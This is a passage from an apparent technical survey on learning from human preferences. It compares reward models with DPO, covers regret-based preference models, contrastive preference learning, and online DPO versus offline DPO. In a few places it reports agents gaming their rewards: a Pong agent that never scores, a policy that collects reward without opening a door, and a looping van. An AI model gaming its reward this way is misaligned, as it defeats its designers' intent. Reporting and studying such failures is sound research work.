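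*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* turns this into a task in which both sets of weights can be written down exactly. A response has two tokens, a and b, and the reward is

$$r(a,b)=\beta\big[w\cdot\psi(a)+\psi_1(a,b)\big]$$

Here ψ(a) is the list of d features of the first token, and w is a list of d weights, of which only k are non-zero. The second token also has d features, but the reward uses only the first of them, ψ₁. The construction makes that feature depend on both tokens:

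$$\psi_1(a,b)=\psi_1(b)+v\cdot\psi(a)$$

where v is a list of weights with few or no zeros. The reference policy chooses the second token without regard to the first, so the value of having written a is βv·ψ(a) plus a constant. The best policy must add this value to the first token's own reward, which makes its weights w + v. With four features, the weights on the first token might be as follows.

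| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (w) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of what follows (v) | 0.5 | −1 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| Best policy (w + v) | 0.5 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.8 |

The reward model does not have to learn v, because the second token's feature already contains v·ψ(a). The policy cannot use that feature in the same way, because v·ψ(a) is the same for every candidate second token and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

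The difference therefore comes from choosing one token at a time. If a policy scored whole responses with a single set of weights, the best weights would be the same sparse weights as the reward's, and according to the paper, the two methods would then need the same number of comparisons.

### The separation theorem

Both model classes contain the right answer in this task, unlike in the misspecification cases, so any gap comes from limited data. The theorem gives these errors, up to constants.

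| Model | Estimator | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | ℓ0-constrained | At most k log d/n |
| Reward model | ℓ1-regularised | At most √(k log d/n) |
| DPO | Maximum likelihood | At most d/n |
| DPO | Any | At least d/n, once n is of order d² log d |

The theorem rests on narrow assumptions. Rewards are linear in the features, and so are log-probabilities apart from normalization. Both learners already know the correct weights for the second token. Each response in the data is a single token written twice, which reduces the problem to learning about one token, and the pairs differ about equally in all directions of the feature space. The proofs do not directly cover three or more tokens, although the paper argues that the intuition carries over. Practical methods for sparse reward models, such as *SparseRM* (2025), do not depend on this theorem. *DDO-RM* (2026), which favours training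 a reward model first, calls the separation results "deliberately stylized" and declines to conclude that reward models are always better.

The condition in the last row of the table also requires a very large dataset. For d = 4,096, d² log d is about 140 million comparisons, while InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts could have yielded at most about 1.2 million. With 140 million comparisons, d/n is only 0.00003, so the theorem proves a large ratio between two tiny errors. For smaller datasets, the theorem still guarantees that the ℓ0-constrained reward model does well, but it does not prove that DPO does badly.

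The ℓ1 bound in the table doesn't establish a gap either. If k is 10, the bound is about 0.0008 at 140 million comparisons, which is well above DPO's lower limit. Proving an advantage for a reward model that someone could train in practice would take a sharper bound, such as the faster of Yao and colleagues' two rates.

"Any estimator" has a restricted meaning here too, because the lower bound treats the policy's weights as an arbitrary list of d numbers. A trainer who worked out v from the features and the reference policy could subtract it and search for a sparse remainder, and DPO would then achieve the sparse rate as well. The comparisons contain enough information for this. For a real language model, however, finding v would mean computing the value of every token. Swamy and colleagues met the same difficulty when they considered restricting DPO to policies that are optimal for simple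 rewards.

A second theorem extends the result from rewards to policies. It bounds how far each policy falls short of the best value of the KL-penalised objective. With 4,096 features, 10 of them relevant, and 140 million comparisons, the shortfall is at most 0.05 for two-stage RLHF with the ℓ0-constrained estimator and at least 0.12 for DPO, again ignoring constants. If 172 features are relevant, the upper bound for RLHF rises to 0.20 and the theorem no longer shows that either method is better. The lower bound for DPO also assumes an adversary who picks the vocabulary and the reference policy after training to expose any remaining error.

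### How many features matter

Yao and colleagues tested sparse reward models on comparisons from rm-static, which contains replies written by machines, and SHP, which contains text written by people. They froze the language model Llama-3.2-1B, which produces 2,048 features, and trained only a final layer of weights, with and without the ℓ1 penalty. The penalty improved accuracy on unseen pairs by at least 3%.

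| Dataset | Features kept with 800 comparisons | Features kept with 3,200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| rm-static | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| SHP | 4.2% | 7.2% |

The claim that 4.2% to 7.5% of features matter comes from these shares, but they measure how many weights the estimator kept, not how many features influence people. Yao and colleagues set the penalty to 0.5/√n, so it was half as large with 3,200 comparisons as with 800, and the estimator kept more features. The share would probably be higher with larger datasets. The penalty also tends to keep only one of several features that carry the same information, which makes the reward look sparser than it is.

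The next table applies these shares to a model with 4,096 features. It lists how many comparisons are needed for an error of 0.1 under the two sparse rates, with natural logarithms and all constants set to 1. The dense rate, d/n, requires about 41,000 comparisons.

| Relevant features | Using k log d/n | Saving | Using k log(d/k)/n | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 307 (7.5%) | 25,500 | 1.6 times | 8,000 | 5 times |
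| 172 (4.2%) | 14,300 | 2.9 times | 5,500 | 8 times |
| 10 (0.24%) | 830 | 49 times | 600 | 68 times |

At the measured shares the advantage is modest, and under the rate in the separation theorem it disappears once the reward depends on about 12% of the features. The advantage is large only for a much sparser reward, such as one that depends on 10 features. Even these advantages assume that sparse and dense estimation have similar constants, and the constants are not small. The constant in Yao and colleagues' guarantee for the ℓ0-constrained estimator is about 1,300 in the simplest case. The table shows how the requirements compare but not how many comparisons a developer should collect.

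### Whether ordinary reward models benefit

Developers do not normally use either of the sparse estimators. Liu, Shi and Sun describe standard practice as training all of the reward model's parameters on the Bradley–Terry loss alone, which does not favour sparse weights. In the two-token task, the guarantee for the reward model under this plain maximum-likelihood method is d/n, the same as for DPO.

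An older result suggests that this is more than a weakness of the proof. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studied algorithms whose predictions stay the same when the feature space is rotated, for example by replacing two features with their scaled sum and difference. A reward that depends on one feature may depend on hundreds after a rotation, so an algorithm that treats the two cases alike cannot take advantage of there being only one relevant feature. Ng proved that every such algorithm needs, in the worst case, a number of examples proportional to the number of features, even if only one is relevant. The class includes logistic regression with no penalty or with a penalty on squared weights, and neural networks trained in the usual way from symmetric random starting weights. With an ℓ1 penalty, logistic regression needs a number of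 examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. In Ng's simulations with 100 examples and one relevant feature, logistic regression with the ℓ1 penalty still had a low error rate with 1,000 features, while the error with the squared penalty approached 50%, the same as guessing.

The theorem applies better to training a reward model's new final layer on frozen features than to full fine-tuning. A pretrained network does not start from symmetric random weights, and fine-tuning can change its features, perhaps by strengthening the few that predict the judgements. The worst case may also be rare, because Yao and colleagues' lower bound depends on the number of independent directions in which the paired responses differ, which can be far smaller than d. If real responses differ in only a few hundred directions, ordinary training needs fewer comparisons than the feature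 count suggests, but the same could be true of DPO.

In Yao and colleagues' experiments with full fine-tuning, adding the ℓ1 penalty to the final layer raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points across three models and both datasets. On rm-static, for example, Llama-3.2-3B went from 68.4% to 69.4%. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because they tried 13 penalty strengths and reported the one with the best average accuracy. Either ordinary fine-tuning already captures most of the benefit of sparsity, or there is little benefit to capture at this scale. *SparseRM* builds sparsity in more directly. It finds directions related to preferences with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity using a small number of active features, and trains a single-layer scorer on those directions.

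*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* tests the predicted difference in data requirements on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). The researchers took between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which judges marked which response was safer and, separately, which was better. They trained one copy of the model with DPO and another as a reward model, with three random seeds for each. As the datasets shrank, the reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards on both kinds of judgement.

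The result agrees with the theorem's direction but does not test its mechanism. The reward models had no sparsity penalty, and nobody measured how many features the judgements depended on. GPT-2 Large has 1,280 features, so the lower bound for DPO would apply only with about 12 million comparisons or more. Both methods used the same training settings, which the researchers had not tuned extensively and may have suited one method better. A more likely explanation than sparsity is that DPO's policy also has to learn token values, whether or not the reward is sparse.

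## Experiments in simulated control tasks

Simulated robot tasks and video games have a true reward written by a programmer, which training on human judgements of text lacks. Researchers can hide that reward from the learner, train a policy on comparisons alone, and then measure how much of the hidden reward it earns compared with a policy trained on the reward directly.

### Robots and Atari games with the reward hidden

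Christiano and colleagues trained agents from preference comparisons on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while training the policy on the model's scores. They also ran a scripted judge that always picked the clip with more true reward, which let them separate the performance lost by using comparisons from the performance lost to human error.

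On the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400 scripted comparisons, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. Training on scripted comparisons matched or came close to training on the true reward on *BeamRider* and *Pong*, approached it more slowly on *Seaquest* and *Qbert*, and never reached it on *SpaceInvaders* and *Breakout*. Training on 5,500 human comparisons per game usually worked about as well as training on scripted ones, or slightly worse. On *Qbert*, the agent trained on human comparisons did not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game *Enduro*, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than the one trained on the true reward. These human results come from a single run per task, and an author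 supplied the judgements for two of the robots.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that training on comparisons can beat training on the reward that the comparisons are meant to recover, because the fitted reward is denser in time. In *Enduro* the agent scores by passing other cars, which rarely happens through random exploration. A clip that contains a pass usually also contains the approach, and the reward model is trained only on which clip won, so it can give some credit to the approach as well. The policy then earns reward for closing in on a car before it has ever passed one. A reward model that fit the scripted judge perfectly would be unlikely to spread reward this way, so with that judge the benefit probably comes from an approximation error that happens to help. Human comparisons also make the reward denser, because the contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing,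 while the scripted judge scores two clips without a pass as a tie.

Some variations on the method are relevant to the theorems about whole-trajectory judgements. Longer clips gave more information per judgement but less per frame. Training the reward model on each clip's exact total reward instead of on comparisons gave much worse results on the robotics tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely in scale. On Atari, neither kind of label was consistently better. Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training also worked badly. In *Pong*, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so its rallies were endless.

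The method could also train behaviour for which nobody had written a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour.

### What a comparison of clips measures

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how well the agent is acting. They measure this by the clip's regret, the amount by which its actions fall short of the best ones available:

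$$\text{regret}(c)=\sum_{t}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here V*(s) is the expected return from state s under the optimal policy, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each term is the negative of the optimal advantage, so a clip in which every action is optimal has zero regret. If transitions are deterministic, the intermediate values cancel, and the regret is V* at the start of the clip, minus the partial return, minus V* at the end.

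Suppose a van loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination, which is five cells away along a corridor.

| Clip | Partial return | V* at start | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the destination | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts that judgements will split evenly between the two clips. The regret model, which applies the same logistic function to the difference in regret, predicts that 98% of judgements will favour the first.

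Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify the set of optimal policies, with or without noise in the judgements. Clips of perfect play have the lowest possible regret, so they rank at the top, and together they show which actions are optimal in each state. Comparisons based on partial return can fail to identify the optimal policies, because without noise they reveal only the order of the outcomes. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and the safe option pays nothing. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if the prize were 9, even though the order of the outcomes would be the same. Judges who go by regret prefer either gambling clip to the safe one when the prize is 11, even the clip that loses, and prefer the safe clip when the prize is 9.

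Tasks that can end early cause a problem even when judgements are noisy. Adding 2 to the reward of every step in the corridor changes the partial returns of all two-step clips by the same amount, so no comparison of equally long clips can detect it. But the reward for each step rises from −1 to 1, and the best policy becomes driving around forever. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues that fragments determine every reward avoids this problem because it allows comparisons of fragments with different lengths. Christiano and colleagues avoided it by making every episode the same length, although the reason they gave was that ending an episode when a robot falls over gives the agent information about the task.

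The regret model also has a weakness, since it assumes that judges can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true when judges lack expertise, which is often when trainers most want a learned policy.

### How people judge clips

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks added or subtracted small amounts. After removing subjects who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

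The regret model predicted held-out preferences with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for guessing. Roughly, the regret model gave the option people chose a probability of 57%, and the partial return model gave it 54%. The difference is real but small, and both models leave most of the variation unexplained. A separate test also favored the regret model, because among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

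The choice of model affected the learned policies more when data were scarce. With roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, rewards fitted under the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than those fitted under the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both always led to near-optimal policies. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial-return model's performance. Without that batch, that model produced policies worse than random driving.

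The subjects knew the exact reward because they had been taught it during the experiment, and they judged only one map. Later experiments suggest that trainers can also partly influence which preference model best describes people's choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer people towards one model or the other without changing the reward.

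| Intervention | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying each clip's partial return or regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to calculate it | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, then judging another | Yes | None detected |
| Changing only the question | Small | Not statistically significant |

The partial return group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", the regret group was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and the control group was asked which path they preferred. The displays were tested on about 40 people per group, but the other interventions on only 9 or 10, so a missing effect in the table may reflect a small sample. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that untrained people were already close to the regret model, so there was less room to move them closer to it. In the experiment with two games, the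 regret model fitted the untrained group better than the partial return model fitted the group trained on partial return.

Other proposals differ in how much they expect judges to know about what happens after a clip. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) adds the judge's expected future reward to the partial return, and shows that a learner can infer the judge's goals even when that expectation is wrong. *SP3O* (2026) uses the value of continuing with the policy under evaluation, so judges need to understand how that policy behaves but not what the best policy would do.

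### When an advantage passes for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why most reward models work even if people judge by regret, in which case the assumption used to train them would be wrong. The usual preference model, based on reward, and the one based on regret both add up one number per step and compare the sums. Fitting those numbers to regret-based judgements therefore produces an estimate of the optimal advantage, even if the trainer calls it a reward.

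The exact optimal advantage is a good reward. It is the true reward after potential shaping with V* as the potential, so it has the same optimal policies. Its highest value in every state is zero, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest immediate reward. In the corridor, the true reward is −1 for a step in either direction, while the advantage is 0 for a step towards the destination and −2 for a step away. In tests on 100 small grid tasks, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from an estimated advantage than from the true reward. This is another possible explanation for the success of human feedback on *Enduro*, since people who favour progress are supplying something close to an advantage.

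Estimation errors bring back the problem with early endings. Adding 1.5 to every advantage in the corridor leaves all comparisons of equally long clips unchanged, but makes a step forward worth 1.5 and a step back worth −0.5. The van now earns 1 point each time it goes forward and back, so it can keep earning points forever without arriving. An error in the other direction can make an agent end a task it should continue.

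Knox and colleagues compared treating the estimated advantage as a reward with taking the action that has the highest estimated advantage. Adding the same constant to every estimate does not affect the second method. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the better method was the one they had predicted from whether the agent could gain reward by going round in a loop and whether the best policy ends the task. Treating the advantage as a reward was therefore usually harmless in these small tasks, but nobody knows what determines in advance whether the loop's reward will be positive or negative.

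Letting clips continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for each further step, reduces the problem. A judge who compares clips by regret is indifferent between two steps towards the destination and one step into it followed by one step of rest. The shifted reward wrongly puts the first clip ahead by 1.5, so the comparisons can now expose the error. In the experiments, this change brought the highest estimated advantage in each state closer to zero, though not all the way.

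The same argument offers a new interpretation of how developers train chatbots. Two-stage RLHF usually maximises the score of each reply alone, even though a conversation has many turns. This is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero between turns (the discount between tokens is a separate choice). If the score is a reward, ignoring all later turns needs a justification, and Knox and colleagues found none in the work they discuss. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already includes the effect on later turns, so maximising it one reply at a time is correct.

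Suppose a user makes a vague request, and one possible reply is a clarifying question, which isn't useful yet but makes the next answer better. Annotators may prefer the question if they consider how the conversation will continue, and the usual training then teaches the model to ask. But if they consider only immediate help, they will prefer a direct answer, and the model can't learn the later benefit from the same training code. The reinterpretation therefore depends on how annotators judge replies. The evidence for the regret model comes from simulated vans on a grid, so it doesn't show how annotators judge replies in a conversation.

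### Contrastive preference learning

Fitting a reward under the regret model is expensive, because V* and Q* change whenever the candidate reward changes. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the problem by never fitting a reward. They use an objective that includes a bonus for randomness with weight α, under which the optimal policy and the optimal advantage determine each other:

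$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

Substituting this into the regret model leaves the policy as the only unknown. For clips $c_1$ and $c_2$, with γ = 1,

$$P(c_1\succ c_2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{c_1}\alpha\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)-\sum_{c_2}\alpha\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)$$

Training adjusts a policy to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. If α is 1 and the policy in the corridor steps towards the destination 90% of the time, it gives the two forward steps a probability of 0.81 and the two backward steps 0.01. The predicted odds that a judge prefers the forward clip are therefore 81 to 1. Because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, training cannot add an arbitrary constant to all the log probabilities, and this removes the problem with early endings.

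This is the same substitution that produces DPO, applied to the advantage instead of the reward. It gives exactly the DPO loss when there is a reference policy and each clip is a single action from the same state. The multi-step version also works in random environments, unlike the token-level derivation of DPO. However, the method makes a stronger assumption about people, that they judge the decision and disregard luck.

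With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well. If judges compare only two of three possible actions and prefer each equally often, a policy that gives those two actions probabilities of 0.5 each fits as well as one that gives them 0.1 each and the third action 0.8. The second policy, however, mostly takes an action that no judge has seen. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected clip less weight in the loss, which favours policies that keep their probability on actions in the data.

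"Contrastive Preference Learning: Learning from Human Feedback without RL" tested its method on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things like open drawers and press buttons. The clips were 64 steps long and came from policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline, P-IQL, fitted a reward model and then ran an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. With 10,000 comparisons and direct access to the positions of objects, contrastive preference learning beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When the policies worked from images, it and P-IQL were about equal on most tasks, although contrastive preference learning did better when the data included comparisons between all pairs of clips. It trained from images in 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million for P-IQL.

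The labels in these tests came from an expert policy's value estimates, so they followed the regret model by design. This is less unfair to P-IQL than it sounds, because its reward model was then learning an advantage, which is an easy reward to optimise. But the tests do not measure how well contrastive preference learning works with people whose judgements don't follow the regret model. A smaller experiment used 100 or 500 human preferences on D4RL, a collection of recorded robot behaviour, with scores scaled so that 100 is roughly expert level. Preference Transformer is another two-stage method, whose reward model takes the whole clip as input.

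| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Hejna and colleagues suspect that the result on the second dataset was poor because all its labels came from one person following rules decided in advance. If so, it is an example of how assuming the wrong preference model can hurt performance. Because there were so few labels, they also had to train a separate network to predict preferences and use it to label more pairs, so this version still involved some reward modelling.

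### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Most newer methods still learn mainly from scripted judges. *SENIOR* (2025) uses one on MetaWorld to save time and treats training on the environment's own reward as the upper limit on performance. Others take labels from an expert policy, as *PAWS* (2026) does on the grounds that relative action quality is closer to how people compare behaviour. The source of the labels partly determines which methods look good, since each kind of label suits the methods that assume it. Researchers can also add flaws to scripted judges. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts a standard set of five, including random errors, short memory and skipped questions, though these are still a programmer's guesses about how people judge.

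*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review that found that fewer than half of the algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than the researchers themselves. In the paper's own study, the eight participants often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns, but the policies learned from their ratings were only slightly worse than those learned from simulated ratings. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score across seven datasets of 78.6 with labels from a scripted judge and 75.5 with labels from people. Human labels did about as well on five of the datasets, and the whole gap comes from two walking tasks, on one of which the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

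A more basic doubt is whether the "true" reward measures the behaviour people want. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to perform stunts and found that hand-written rewards agreed with human judgement only 60.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their method reached 88.4% of the performance of a policy trained on a hand-shaped reward, against 55.2% for an earlier preference method. Because hand-written rewards agreed so weakly with human judgement, a human viewer might not notice the remaining 11.6% gap. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), the new method earned the highest return on a door-opening task but had a fairly low success rate, because a policy could collect the reward without opening the door.

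D4RL has a different flaw, known as the "survival instinct". Offline training on some of its datasets can produce good policies even from wrong rewards, because staying close to the recorded behaviour is enough. A high score on those datasets is therefore weak evidence that a method learned what people wanted. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) mostly avoids D4RL for this reason.

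### Differences from text

The difference between the partial return and regret models mostly disappears for single responses. If two deterministic trajectories start in the same state and run to the end, their regrets differ by the same amount as their returns, so both models predict the same preference. Comparisons of complete responses to the same prompt have this form when the conversation ends with the response. Evidence that people judge by regret therefore does not count against ordinary reward models for single-turn tasks. It matters when people judge unfinished work, such as one reply in a long conversation or part of an agent's run. Hejna and colleagues knew of no dataset of multi-step preferences for language models in 2023, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, training pipelines had not yet widely adopted multi-turn comparisons.

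The numbers of comparisons do not carry over either. The robotics rewards recovered from 700 comparisons were simple functions of distances, positions and velocities, and a viewer could see in a few seconds whether a robot was moving well. Nobody can check a long proof that quickly. If a judge misses an error in the proof, the judge's preferences will not fit the regret model or the partial-return model, because both assume that the judge knows how good each step was.

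The learning problem also differs. The policies that outperformed those trained on the true reward started out acting randomly and had to discover useful actions, which a denser reward helps with most. A pretrained language model already produces sensible text, so it may benefit less from a denser reward.

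## Direct training against a reward model with reinforcement learning

Experiments on language models rarely have a hidden reward to check against, so researchers usually rely on a judge, often another language model. Comparing DPO with PPO poses a further problem because switching from one to the other changes three things at once.

| Method | Reward | Training text | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Implicit | Fixed dataset | Classification loss |
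| Preference distillation | Explicit | Fixed dataset | Classification loss |
| Online DPO | Explicit | The policy's own responses | Classification loss |
| PPO | Explicit | The policy's own responses | Policy gradient |

If PPO beats DPO, the reason could be the separate reward model, the fresh text the model generates during training, or the optimiser. Preference distillation and online DPO let researchers change one of these at a time.

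Online DPO usually begins like two-stage RLHF, with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The policy then writes several responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses typically become a new pair for the DPO loss, without further human judgment. Fully online training repeats the sampling and scoring for every update, while iterative DPO does it in a few large rounds. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places such methods between offline preference training and reinforcement learning, and notes that they can only improve on what the policy writes.

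### Two routes from the same comparisons

The equivalence theorems of Swamy and colleagues predict no difference between the two routes. They used online DPO to test this prediction with the optimiser held fixed, training Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same human comparisons. The reward model differed only by an extra linear layer that outputs a score.

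For the online route, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the training pair. Both routes used the same loss and settings, which the researchers had tuned at length for offline DPO. GPT-4o then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the win rates, averaged over three runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
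|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the starting checkpoint | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the starting checkpoint beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes, with the same number of gradient steps. After offline DPO, a round of online DPO improved the smaller model far more than a second pass over the human data did. The reward model could therefore still improve a policy that had already trained on the same comparisons.

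GPT-4o's judgments might be biased toward something about the online models' style. To check this, Swamy and colleagues also computed the training objective, which combines the likelihood of the human comparisons with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The online round improved this objective too.

Each run used a single batch of responses, generated by the model it started from. The experiment therefore shows the value of a reward model's labels on the policy's own text, but not the value of generating new responses as training proceeds.

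### Testing the explanations

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap, including that the new pairs make a good policy easier to find, even though they contain no new human judgements. If so, more pairs should help further. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. Extra pairs therefore soon add little, though the original batch may still have helped by making a good policy easier to find.

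Another possibility was that reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset from the starting checkpoint's own summaries and had GPT-4o compare them. On this dataset, offline DPO reached 56.8%, online DPO from the starting checkpoint reached 58.8%, and online DPO from the offline DPO model reached 65.2%. They stress the last figure, which shows that a reward model still helps when the data are narrow.

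But the gap between the two methods that began at the starting checkpoint shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because online DPO was then only relabelling the kind of text already in the offline data. If they are right, some of the advantage in the main experiment probably came from training on the model's own kind of text.

A third explanation was that explicit reward models generalise better. The researchers used comparisons held out from training to test three methods of scoring a summary. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the human verdict; guessing would give 0.5.

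| Scoring method | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Policy's log-probability, trained without a reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

Each scorer then picked the best of up to 25 new summaries. With enough candidates, the scorers ranked in the same order, so the separate reward model was better on both familiar and new text. Swamy and colleagues accept this finding but argue that it leaves open why one scorer learned more, since the scorers had almost the same network and the same data.

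### Judging and writing

Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. They point to evidence that large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. A reward model can benefit from this tendency even though it isn't restricted to simple functions, and it can benefit more than a DPO policy, which also has to represent token values.

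Their evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them comes from varying the sizes of the two models. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one gave no visible improvement. Making the policy larger did improve the summaries.

If this explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model. They first asked for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. Offline DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and a further round of online DPO raised it only to 23.2%.

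They then replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a formula that measures how many words of a human-written summary reappear in the same order in the model's summary. The models never saw the human-written summary. A perfect judge would have to know it, and a model that knew it could get a perfect score by copying it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, an added round of online DPO scored 0.352, and a second offline pass scored 0.358.

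Both results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. A dataset can cover a much larger share of plausible two-word summaries than of full-length ones, so coverage could also explain the small gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model was probably poor because the post does not determine the wording of the hidden summary. Training against a poor reward model should not help under any explanation.

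The explanation also predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited comparisons, because they would determine the right policy everywhere. In an earlier version of the experiments, Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the data and found a steady gap of 10 to 12 points. They conclude that the full dataset is probably far too small for the gap to close. The prediction is therefore untested, and so is their expectation that the gap will be larger in longer tasks that need more planning.

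### Coverage and the KL penalty

An earlier explanation is about responses missing from the data. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B a probability of almost 0.5 each and gives C one in a million. The data contain only comparisons of A with B, in which judges prefer A 73% of the time, and β is 1. The DPO loss then depends only on how much more likely A is than B under the trained policy.

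| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | almost never | 0.11 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 2.7% | 90% | 12 |

Both policies have the lowest possible DPO loss, although policy 2 nearly always gives C, a response that no judge has seen. Two-stage RLHF samples from the policy during training, so the KL penalty would immediately count against policy 2. The best policy under the penalised objective would give C as often as A only if the reward model scored C about 13 points higher than A.

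In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved formal versions of this argument. To guarantee a good policy, DPO needs data that cover every response any candidate policy might give, whereas two-stage RLHF needs coverage only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. The second condition is weaker but can still be hard to meet, because a policy with a modest KL divergence can make a rare response vastly more likely. The theorems assume that the reward model's scores are bounded but place no similar limit on DPO's implicit reward. They therefore don't contradict Swamy and colleagues' theorem, in which both methods choose from the same set of functions.

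To test the explanation, Song and colleagues built HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it from responses newly sampled from the policy. HyPO needs no labels for these responses and no reward model. The results on the Reddit summarisation task were as follows.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
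| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that adjusts for length, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 30.7% when trained with HyPO and 28.4% when trained with DPO. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DPO lowered the original model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Fresh text is therefore useful even when it is used only to measure the penalty. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's win rate on summaries was below published results for PPO, so the penalty does not explain the whole gap.

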